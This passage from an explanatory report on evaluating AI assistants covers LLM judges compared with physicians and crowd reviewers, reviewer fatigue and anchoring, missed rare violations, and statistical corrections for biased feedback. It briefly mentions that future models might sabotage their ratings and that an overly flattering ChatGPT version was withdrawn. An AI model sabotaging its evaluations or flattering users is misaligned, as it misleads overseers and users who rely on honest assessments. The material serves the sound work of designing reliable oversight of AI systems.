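Results also vary by task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians who had scored answers to five sets of medical cases.

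| Cases | Physicians with one another | Best judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| NEJM case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The best judge did at least as well as the physicians on three sets, but no single judge did so on all five. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed on only 28% to 30%. Without physicians' labels, a hospital that had chosen Claude for its results on emergency cases would not have known about its low agreement on the landmark cases.

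Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model on only 2 to 46 cases per set, and it matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement on three sets. On the landmark cases, fine-tuning on 93 scored answers raised its agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting examples in the prompt was less reliable and lowered agreement on one set from 76% to 67%. Experts may therefore be more useful labelling a small training set and a separate test set than grading every answer.

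Models are also getting better at writing the criteria. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how clinicians' and a model's criteria ranked the same AI-written notes. In the later experiments, the model's rankings agreed with individual clinicians' at 0.42 to 0.46, where 1 means an identical order, and clinicians agreed with one another at 0.38 to 0.43. The model overtook the clinicians partly because their agreement with one another had fallen from its initial range of 0.47 to 0.57.

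A model can score well overall and still have a specific weakness. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech trained a model on the choices of teaching assistants in a university probability course. For each student's answer, a teaching assistant could pick one of two AI comments, edit it or write a new one. In a blind test, ten current or former staff preferred the trained model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%. A GPT-4o judge scored the trained model's comments 0.724 overall and the teachers' 0.682.

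Yet the assistants wrote their own comments for 49% to 71% of answers, depending on the assignment. Habit may explain some of this, but they may also have done so because the trained model was worse at suggesting improvements. The judge gave it 0.163 on that criterion, about half the teachers' 0.321. *AI Consilium* (2026) sensibly concludes from similar results in medicine that developers should test a judge against experts separately for each criterion.

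### Reasons to keep people involved

Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved as AI raters improve because people and models have different strengths, human preferences define what counts as a good answer, and future models might sabotage their ratings. The obvious objection is that, in their own experiment, having crowd workers label everything would have produced more errors than the AI rater made.

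The different strengths of people and AI judges are useful only if a company can find the items on which people do better. Low-confidence sentences were one such group in the DeepMind study, and omissions in medical notes are probably another. Both groups could shrink as the judges improve, but people improve too. The average accuracy of individual raters in the DeepMind study rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. The company therefore has to keep measuring how well both people and judges do.

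Customers are by definition the authority on what they prefer, but one reviewer may not share most customers' preferences. A judge that has learned that most customers like short replies may predict their reactions better than a reviewer who likes long ones. This argument therefore supports letting people write the policy and regularly asking a broad range of customers what they prefer. It gives little reason to have a reviewer label every reply, and no reason to do so for questions of fact, such as whether a claim arrived within 60 days.

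The argument from limited trust is the strongest of the three because it holds even if reviewers are less accurate than the judge. Suppose reviewers are right on 80% of damage claims and their errors are independent of the judge's. If the judge is wrong on 5% of claims, the two will disagree on about 23 in 100. If a missing rule makes the judge wrong on 40%, they will disagree on about 44 in 100. The shop can see from this increase that something is wrong, though not which labels are wrong. The check is useful even if the shop doesn't suspect the judge of deception, since an outdated policy would cause the same increase.

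Reviewers must be more accurate when the errors they look for are rare. If they wrongly object to 1% of acceptable replies, a random safety check of 2,900 replies that contains three real violations will also produce about 29 false alarms, and a second person will have to tell them apart.

### Sorting the checks

A team can sort its checks by asking whether the policy settles the case, how much harm an error could do, and whether anyone could undo it. The policy question comes first because neither a model judge nor a human reviewer can apply a rule that doesn't exist. If a rule is missing, outdated or in conflict with another, the person responsible for the policy decides, and the model judge can then relabel similar items.

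Once the rule is clear, the possible harm determines how much people check. Withdrawing a model, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, doesn't undo the effects of advice that a customer has already followed.

| Situation | Example at the shop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Policy doesn't settle the case | A box stayed shut for 34 days, so the damage may not have happened in transit | The returns manager sets the rule, then the judge applies it |
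| Severe harm that no one can undo | A customer mentions wanting to die, or a lamp smokes | A person reads every flag, and reviewers search passed replies for misses |
| Serious harm that the shop can put right | The assistant wrongly refuses a replacement | The judge labels, and people check a sample of these claims before each release |
| Minor harm | A reply is too long or too formal | The judge labels, with a small random audit |

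If a case fits both of the first two rows, the shop should treat it as dangerous until someone has settled the rule. The shop shouldn't move a check out of the second row just because a judge has high average accuracy, since the shop can't repair the few errors that remain.

With 500 reviews a week, the shop could read all of its roughly 240 safety flags, check 60 damage claims and use the remaining 200 reviews for random replies that the judge passed. At that rate, 2,900 random checks would take more than 14 weeks, and if the shop releases a new version every month, it would have released three by then.

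## Keeping reviewers attentive and independent

All these checks depend on reviewers reading each item and making up their own minds. A tired reviewer may click without reading. An anchored reviewer reads the item but drifts towards a suggestion shown before they decided. These failures need separate remedies, such as breaks for tiredness and hiding the judge's label for anchoring.

### What careless labels cost

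Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe inattention with a single number, η (eta). A reviewer labels an item with care with probability η and otherwise picks one of the two answers at random. If a careful reviewer is right with probability a, then

accuracy = η × a + (1 − η) × 0.5

At η = 0.8, a reviewer who would be right 95% of the time with full attention is right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of the time.

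This is enough to make some reviews less accurate than the judge. With full attention, the shop's reviewers produced 25 more correct labels than the judge on 500 random conversations and 150 more on 500 hard ones. At η = 0.8, they produce 20 fewer than the judge on the random conversations and only 110 more on the hard ones.

A coin toss is a reasonable model of how a reviewer who has stopped reading chooses between two drafts, but it overestimates how many violations that reviewer would catch in safety checks. The reviewer will probably click "acceptable" every time, because nearly every reply is. If reviewers read only 80% of replies carefully and recognise 80% of the violations in those, they catch 64% of all violations. They would need almost 4,600 random checks instead of 2,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the shop's 100 missed violations. At 200 checks a week, that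 takes 23 weeks.

Having an expert relabel some of a reviewer's items is a poor way to estimate η for preferences, because careful people also disagree. Suppose 77% of careful people would choose the same answer in each pair. A fully careful reviewer then agrees with the expert on about 65% of pairs, and a reviewer with η = 0.8 agrees on about 62%. Telling these two reviewers apart with a 5% risk of error either way takes roughly 3,000 checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test, given how the population would vote on each pair, needs 100 to 500 checked labels per person on three of four public datasets.

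They propose giving reviewers some items twice. The chance that a reviewer repeats the same choice is

P(same choice) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

where δ allows for careful reviewers who sometimes change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful reviewer repeats 95% of choices and one with η = 0.8 repeats 86%. About 110 repeated items can separate them. If five reviewers at the shop each label 100 items a week and ten of those are repeats, the answer arrives in eleven weeks. The shop should swap the order of the drafts the second time, or a reviewer who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

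### Signs of fatigue in real labels

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed a labelling project from start to finish. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Over the same period, the average length of a run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, most consistently for two of the three students. The later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines at their university.

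Inattentive annotators would probably give the same label in longer runs, but the evidence is weak. Given the corpus's overall mix of labels, randomly ordered tweets would produce runs averaging about 1.6, so the last runs were only slightly longer than that. A batch with more negative tweets could have the same effect, and with three annotators, one person's bad month can move the average.

Labeling speed was a poor warning sign. The students' median time per label fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came before agreement fell sharply, and they spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others. A filter that removes two-second labels will catch only the most obvious cases of inattention.

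The time between the students' labels was the strongest predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who label at the same time apply the boundaries between categories in the same way. However, the early batches had both short gaps and high agreement, so the difference may be partly due to the date rather than the gap. Agreement of 0.98 is also suspiciously high for a task with so many borderline cases. The students may have talked to each other, although they could not see each other's labels in the software.

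*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 917 crowd workers labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. One group checked up to 50 tweets for offensive language, then checked the same tweets for hate speech. Another group did the two tasks in the opposite order. Workers called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that task came first and 54.4% when it came second. They labelled 33.5% of tweets as hate speech when that task came first and 31.8% when it came second.

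Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as one explanation for the poorer second batch. Another is that a tweet seems less offensive to someone who has just been looking for hate speech. Workers gave the fewest labels, 51.6% and 26.8%, when both questions shared a screen. The shop's reviewers may also report fewer problems if one form asks about tone, policy and safety together. Neither study varied the length of a session, so the shop can't use them to determine how many labels a person can make before quality drops.

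### Problems that reviewers rarely see

Reviewers can also miss problems because they seldom find any. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of all the cases then had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 added cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The clinic and the experiment differed in other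 ways, but radiologists would probably try harder when they believe the patients are real.

Adding more reviewers doesn't always help. In one of the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed 51.1% of targets when targets made up a tenth of the items, and pooling their judgements did not reduce the misses. When reviewers err independently, a majority vote reduces misses only if each reviewer misses fewer than half the targets. If three people each miss 30%, their majority vote misses about 22%, but if each misses 51.1%, it misses about 52%.

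However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Reading a support reply also differs from scanning an X-ray, so the shop can't assume these percentages apply to its reviewers. But violations are only about 0.1% of the replies its judge passes, rarer than the targets in any of these experiments.

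### How routing changes the work

Sending only the hard cases to people makes each hour of review heavier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple test of whether a team can keep up:

V × L ≤ C

The number of items reviewers can properly review depends on how long each item takes and how much time the reviewers have. At three minutes an item, 500 reviews take 25 hours. If hard cases take five minutes each, 25 hours cover only 300 of them. If a manager still expects 500, reviewers will give each case three minutes instead of the five it needs. Airbnb's support agents labelled about 11 cases a day alongside their normal work.

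Easy items may also provide some rest. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the routing rule take account of how much work the reviewer has already done. In its model, a person improves during a warm-up and then tires, and only the cases sent to that person add to the fatigue. The idea is sensible, but the fatigue curves are simulated and leave out recovery during breaks.

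Routing also hides how common problems are. About one in six of the replies that the shop's judge flags breaks a safety rule, compared with one in 200 of all replies. A reviewer who sees only flagged replies gets used to the higher rate. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, explains that people become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare, and that what they have just seen affects what they report next. The same reply could therefore get a different verdict in the flagged pile than in the random audit. Reviewers who see only doubtful cases will also struggle to notice a new fault, because they never see the judge's confident mistakes.

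The shop could shuffle its weekly 240 flags, 60 damage claims and 200 random replies into one queue. About 40 of the 500 items, or 8%, would contain a safety violation, whereas reviewers almost never find one when they read the random replies separately. Mixing the items might also lead reviewers to object to more good replies. The queue should hide which replies the judge flagged, since seeing a flag could influence reviewers' decisions.

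### Following the judge's suggestion

Many labelling tools show the model's label and ask a person to confirm or change it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, MIT, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 quotations from conversations in New York about health and vaccines and chose from 20 labels. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted answers on the form.

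GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. Workers took 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. But the suggestions changed the labels a great deal. Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers on each quotation chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format, so telling workers that the labels came from AI did little to keep their judgments independent. The number of quotations labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

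Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels people had made with its help. The F1 of Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

These workers were still paying attention. They failed 11.6% of simple comprehension checks overall, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't, so attention checks can't detect anchoring. The suggestions also made workers more confident.

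With 20 labels to choose from, a suggestion may sometimes have reminded people of one they had overlooked, and the experiment had no expert answers to show which labels were better. Schroeder and colleagues also used models from 2023 and 2024, and experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. Even with these caveats, the assisted labels are not a sound test of the model. Suppose the shop's reviewers would agree with the judge on 75% of conversations if they worked alone, but they accept its label without thinking on half of them. If they agree at the usual 75% on the other half, measured agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 87.5%. The reviewers will also agree more with one another, which will make the gold set look more reliable even though its labels are less independent.

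The way a form asks for corrections also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check what they believed were AI readings of greenhouse gas figures in company reports. The researchers had written the readings themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a reading. This half let more errors through but rejected fewer correct readings, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the other half. Requiring corrections is still a poor choice for a safety check, where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

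People corrected 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column. They corrected only 31% of errors that they had to apply the task's rules to recognise, even though those rules were on every screen. At the shop, reviewers would probably catch a wrong order number much more often than a refusal that ignores the damage rule.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. People behaved no differently afterwards whether the first three readings were all right or all wrong. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how much the suggestions distorted the labels.

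### Evidence without a verdict

An AI judge can help reviewers without recommending a decision. After the routing experiment, in which people took over the sentences where the AI rater was unsure, Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of showing the AI's work to human raters. The displays combined search results, quotations from web pages, and the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. One showed two opposing arguments. A tenth group worked without AI help. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one.

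Only search results with quotations significantly raised raters' accuracy on the 280 least certain sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this display raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the display and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict with only a confidence score also misled raters, even though the score was genuine and the screen included a warning that the AI could be wrong. The opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored so much text.

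The type of help reviewers get matters especially after routing, because the judge sends them the items where its conclusions are least reliable. Its quotations can still be useful when its conclusion is wrong. Similarly, Skywork's annotators helped most when they could look things up.

With the quotations and a majority vote, routing reached 91.3% accuracy overall, up from 89.3% with unassisted raters. Practice may explain part of that increase, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

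In the last round, with more practised raters, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate than they were when working alone. A display that helps new reviewers could therefore make them less accurate a few months later, so the shop should keep a small group working without assistance for comparison.

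### When reviewers ask a chatbot

A reviewer can also paste the conversation into a chatbot and copy its answer without the company knowing. The company then gets another model's label when it paid for a human's. Reviewers have little reason to admit this, so asking them won't reveal how common it is.

Reviewers who copy a chatbot can hide a problem with the judge as well as add a few wrong labels. If the damage rule went missing, independent reviewers would reveal it, because their disagreement with the judge would rise from about 23 claims in 100 to about 44. But if half of the reviewers began copying a chatbot that gives the same answers as the judge at the time the rule went missing, disagreement would be only 22 in 100 and the dashboard would look normal.

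Models tend to resemble each other, which can help the shop spot a reviewer who is copying their answers. In the MIT experiment, Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's, higher than either model scored against unassisted people. If one reviewer's labels follow several models much more closely than colleagues' labels do, the shop has reason to ask why, though the reviewer may just be good at the job. A sharper test uses gold-set items that people get right and several models get wrong in the same way. A reviewer who keeps giving the models' wrong answer is probably copying it or has a misconception that leads to the same answer, and the shop would want to know about either. An approved tool that finds the policy and the order details would also give reviewers less reason to look for help elsewhere.

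### Remedies and how well researchers have tested them

To reduce anchoring, reviewers can decide before they see the judge's label. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes recording a reviewer's judgement before the machine's recommendation appears, and tracking how often the two differ. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, but they did not test the method. The case for it is still good, because showing suggestions early saved no time in the MIT experiment. Shopify's annotators already label without seeing the judge's verdict.

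If the shop shows the judge's verdict after the reviewer answers, it should keep the reviewer's answers from before and after seeing it. An expert can then check a sample of the cases where the reviewer switched to the judge's answer. If the judge was right in only half of them, switching didn't make the reviewer more accurate.

Even when a tool shows suggestions from the start, its record of approvals can help identify inattentive reviewers. If the judge is wrong on 10% of items and a reviewer notices half of those errors, the chance of 60 approvals in a row is less than 5%. A reviewer who reaches 60 without an objection has probably stopped checking.

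Planting items with known answers has the best experimental support of the ways to help reviewers catch rare problems. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. Adding 50 planted displays to 250 ordinary ones, and showing students the T after each planted display, raised the share of Ts they found in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two target letters, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms did not increase. The planted displays seem to work by making targets feel more common, which also supports mixing flagged and random replies at the shop.

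The benefit was narrow, however. When every planted display contained the same target letter, students got no better at finding the other target letter. Planting replies about smoking lamps may therefore not help reviewers catch replies that overlook a suicide threat, so the shop would need to plant examples of each danger it cares about. Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier tests of seven remedies, in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted items did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

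At the students' rate of one planted item in six, the shop would use 83 of its 500 weekly reviews on planted items. Fewer planted items would be enough to monitor the team but not to rank individuals, because a reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted violations could have a true catch rate anywhere from 46% to 88%.

The evidence for shorter sessions is mostly practical experience. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 labelled memes, had annotators work in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with breaks of 10 to 15 minutes, and limited them to about 40 to 50 memes a day. The daily limit was set after annotators said that they became less attentive beyond it and found sarcasm and offensiveness harder to judge. The limit is a reasonable starting point, but the study did not compare it with longer days.

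Rotation has even less evidence behind it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) assigns work according to annotators' mood and fatigue, but the annotators are simulated. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend two steps that take little effort but are still only proposals: having everyone label a batch within the same short period, and watching for long runs of identical labels.

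In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no consistent effect. The bonus was small, and most people had no realistic chance of winning it. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that, in their model of a company and an annotator, pay that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal contract faster than a pass-or-fail bonus as more items are checked. Checking four times as many items cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter under rising pay, but only to about half under the bonus. They have not tested these contracts on working annotators.

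Beck and colleagues also suggest having one group decide whether a label is wrong and another correct it, so that rejecting a label takes no extra effort. At the shop, a reviewer could reject the judge's label with one click and leave the explanation to a colleague. This is untested too, but it directly addresses the problem they found in their experiment.

A skip button lets a tired or unsure reviewer pass on an item instead of guessing. The "skip" default that Zhao and colleagues propose for Airbnb is still untested. Jain and colleagues let raters skip or answer "can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid both and did not measure how these options affected accuracy. In the coin-toss model, a reviewer with η = 0.8 who skipped every item they would otherwise answer at random would label 80 items in 100 at 95% accuracy, instead of all 100 at 86%. Real reviewers will also skip items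 they find hard or upsetting, so the remaining labels will no longer represent all the shop's conversations.

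## Correcting for the labels that are missing

Suppose a reviewer at the shop receives 500 conversations and skips the 50 hardest. The assistant handled 90% of the other 450 well but only 60% of the hard ones. Its true score is therefore 87%, but the score from the reviewer's labels is 90%. This error is called selection bias, and it occurs when the labelled items differ systematically from the unlabelled ones. Collecting more labels in the same way makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

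Customers also cause selection bias by choosing what to rate. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Saito, 2020) describes this bias in recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products. People mostly watch and rate films they like, but they tend to rate songs they like or dislike and skip the ones in between. Ratings can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the service. The system's earlier recommendations also bias the ratings, because people are more likely to rate what it showed them.

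A company's own rules can have the same effect. The shop's judge is right on 90% of all conversations but only 60% of the doubtful ones routed to people, so testing it on those alone would greatly underestimate its accuracy. Logs can also omit failures, as Shopify's did when they kept only successful queries. If the shop's log leaves out conversations in which the assistant crashed, no later calculation can recover them.

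### Weighting the ratings

Suppose refund chats make up 20% of the shop's 10,000 weekly conversations. Customers find 60% of refund chats and 95% of other conversations satisfactory, but they rate 10% of refund chats and only 1% of the others.

| | Conversations | Satisfactory | Ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund chats | 2,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 120 |
| Other | 8,000 | 7,600 | 80 | 76 |
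| Total | 10,000 | 8,800 | 280 | 196 |

The true share of satisfactory conversations is 88%, but the raw average of the ratings is 196 / 280 = 70%. Refund chats make up a fifth of the traffic but 71% of the ratings.

Post-stratification corrects this by working out the positive share within each group and then weighting each group by its share of the traffic:

estimate = sum over groups of (share of traffic × positive share of ratings)

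For the shop, this is 0.2 × (120 / 200) + 0.8 × (76 / 80) = 0.12 + 0.76 = 88%.

Inverse-propensity weighting gets the same answer from individual ratings. A conversation's propensity is its chance of getting a rating, and each rating counts for one divided by that chance:

estimate = (1 / N) × sum over rated conversations of (rating / chance of a rating)

Here N is the number of conversations, and a rating is 1 if positive and 0 if negative. Each refund rating stands for 10 conversations and each of the other ratings stands for 100, so the estimate is (120 × 10 + 76 × 100) / 10,000 = 88%.

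Large weights make the estimate unstable. If one of the 76 happy customers outside the refund group had been unhappy, the estimate would fall by one point, while the same change in a refund chat would lower it by a tenth of a point. With so few ratings, the margin of error is about four points either way.

The shop can also use the same weights when it trains a reward model on these ratings. It multiplies the penalty for each refund label by 10 and for each other label by 100, so that the model learns from a mix that resembles the real traffic. But Saito warns that the weights remove the bias only if the propensities are right, and that a company can hardly ever estimate them correctly when users decide what to rate.

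### When unhappy customers respond more often

Both methods assume that, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to leave a rating. Suppose instead that dissatisfied customers respond at twice the rate of satisfied ones, while the total number of ratings in each group stays the same. Only about 86 of the 200 refund ratings are then positive, and about 72 of the other 80. The raw average falls to 56%, and post-stratification gives

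0.2 × 0.429 + 0.8 × 0.905 = 81%

Inverse-propensity weighting with the same 10% and 1% also gives 81%. The weights correct the difference between groups but not the difference within them.

If the shop knew that dissatisfied customers were twice as likely to respond, it could double the ratio of positive to negative ratings in each group and recover 88%. If it assumed they were three times as likely, it would get 91%. The shop can't tell from the ratings which assumption is right, because for each group it observes only two numbers, the total ratings and the positive ones, but has three unknowns, the share of satisfied customers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied customers.

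Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to solve this problem at Cisco. They cite a case from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, in which a deployed language model's estimated quality was 34% based on users' ratings and 83% after correction. Some kinds of interaction were over 28 times as likely as others to get feedback. The 83% is itself an estimate, so it doesn't establish what independent reviewers would have found.

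Morandi and Viswanathan tested correction methods against a known satisfaction rate, using a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer. They counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true rate 62.5%. A program grouped the prompts into 18 topics and simulated users who rated only some answers. Satisfied users' response rates ranged from 2% to 12% by topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond.

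| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 26% | – |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 38% | – |
| Topic model that ignores satisfaction | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Response rates depend on satisfaction, same for all topics | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Response rates depend on satisfaction and topic | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| The same, with prior knowledge of response rates | 55% | 38% to 72% |

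Only the last interval contains the true share. It relies on two rough assumptions, that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. In 50 repetitions with new response rates, this method's interval contained the true share every time. The intervals from the topic model that ignores satisfaction, the core method in Gupta and Morandi's paper, never did. They were also narrow, so a manager could easily have trusted them.

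The test favoured the winning method, because the assumed 7% was also the average of the range from which the simulator drew its response rates. When the simulated users responded equally often whether satisfied or not, the method was off by 12.5 points and ordinary inverse-propensity weighting by only 0.2. The intervals were typically about 40 points wide, which is narrow enough to show that a raw average of 26% is badly wrong but too wide for the shop to notice a fall from 88% to 85%. The program also dropped 49% of the answers because their prompts didn't fit any topic, and at a real company the unusual conversations may need the most attention.

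Morandi and Viswanathan say a company can get the two assumptions from its dashboard by supposing about half its users are satisfied. They argue this shortcut is safe if the true share is between 30% and 70%, but Cisco's 83% and the shop's 88% are both outside that range. The shop's dashboard would show about 158 positive and 122 negative ratings. Under the shortcut, these counts would imply that dissatisfied customers are 0.77 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, when they are twice as likely within each group. Correcting each group with 0.77 gives 78%, which is worse than not correcting for satisfaction.

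### Learning from clicks and copies

Companies can also use customers' actions, such as copying a reply or clicking a link in it. This gives them far more data than ratings do, but it makes missing labels harder to interpret. A customer who copies a reply probably found it useful, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or had no reason to copy it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the result of two things: the user likes the answer, and the user is inclined to act. If p is the chance that the user likes it and t the chance that the user acts, then

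P(liked, given no copy) = p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose the shop's customers like 80% of replies. When a reply contains a returns code, 90% of satisfied customers copy it, so there is a 29% chance that a customer who didn't copy the reply still liked it. When a reply explains a delay, only 5% of satisfied customers copy it, so that chance rises to 79%. Treating every uncopied reply as bad would teach the assistant that explanations are bad.

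Their method trains one model to predict p and another to predict t. An uncopied explanation then counts as 79% liked and 21% disliked in training, and the two models update their predictions as they learn. Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, where its predictions explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in users' true preferences, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when uncopied answers counted as disliked. The best of the other correction methods reached 28%, 48% and 75%. Assistants trained with the new reward model also scored higher on three safety tests judged by DeepSeek-V3.2.

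These experiments simulated copies from datasets that already contained explicit ratings, so the results don't show how well the method works on real clicks. The method also has a version of Cisco's problem, because a copy rate of 24% fits p = 0.8 and t = 0.3 as well as it fits p = 0.3 and t = 0.8. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these probabilities are correct. Wang and colleagues also assume that every copy signals approval, but a customer with a cracked lamp might copy the polite refusal into a complaint.

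A company can also ask its users which of two answers they prefer. Users know best what they meant by their own questions, but nobody checks how carefully they choose. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one known to be better. If careful users prefer the better model's answer 70% of the time, a user who picks it only half the time is probably choosing at random, and the company can discard that user's labels.

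This filter can introduce selection bias of its own, because a customer who prefers the weaker model's shorter replies looks the same as a careless one. The company also needs to know how often careful users prefer the better model. Cai and Li suggest estimating this from a few tens of expert labels, but an estimate from 50 labels has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the true figure is 60%, that sample may not show that one model is better.

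### Drawing a random audit sample

If the shop chooses which items to review, it doesn't have to guess why people respond. It can use an audit sample, which a program picks at random for human review, regardless of how the judge rated the items. Unhappy customers are no more likely than happy ones to end up in the sample, so its average needs no correction. With 500 items and a pass rate of 85%, the margin of error is plus or minus 3.1 percentage points, and it is almost the same whether the shop handles 10,000 conversations or a million.

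Reviewers have to answer every item. If they skip 25 of the 500, the missing answers could change the pass rate by up to five points, which is more than the margin of error. The shop should give skipped items to someone else and count "can't tell" as a separate answer. The program also has to sample from all conversations, including the ones that crashed, or the audit will have the same gaps as the log.

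An audit can also make customer ratings more useful. Suppose reviewers ask a random sample of customers who requested refunds whether they were satisfied, and 60% say yes, while only 43% of the ordinary ratings are positive. The ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied customers is 1.5 in the sample and 0.75 in the ratings, so dissatisfied customers must be twice as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. This supplies the missing third number, and the shop can use it to correct later ratings until customers' rating habits change. The reviewers need to ask the customers rather than judge their satisfaction themselves, because a customer may be unhappy with a refusal that a reviewer considers correct.

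### Combining the audit with the judge's labels

The judge labels every conversation, so its average has no missing labels, but it includes all the judge's mistakes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still give an average that is 10 points too high or too low. It can even rank models backwards. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. The judge marks those other correct answers wrong, so better models score lower. At the shop, a new version that learned the damage rule would lose points if the judge hadn't learned it.

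High agreement doesn't remove this risk. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that running statistical tests on raw judge scores produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

Prediction-powered inference uses the audit sample to correct the judge's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it as a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. The formula for an average comes from survey sampling:

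estimate = judge's average over everything + average of (human label − judge's label) on the audit sample

Suppose the judge labels 100,000 replies and passes 92%. On a random sample of 500 of them, it passes 91% and people pass 85%. The judge's pass rate is six points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 92 − 6 = 86%.

The margin of error depends mostly on how much the differences between people and the judge vary:

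margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's labels / N)

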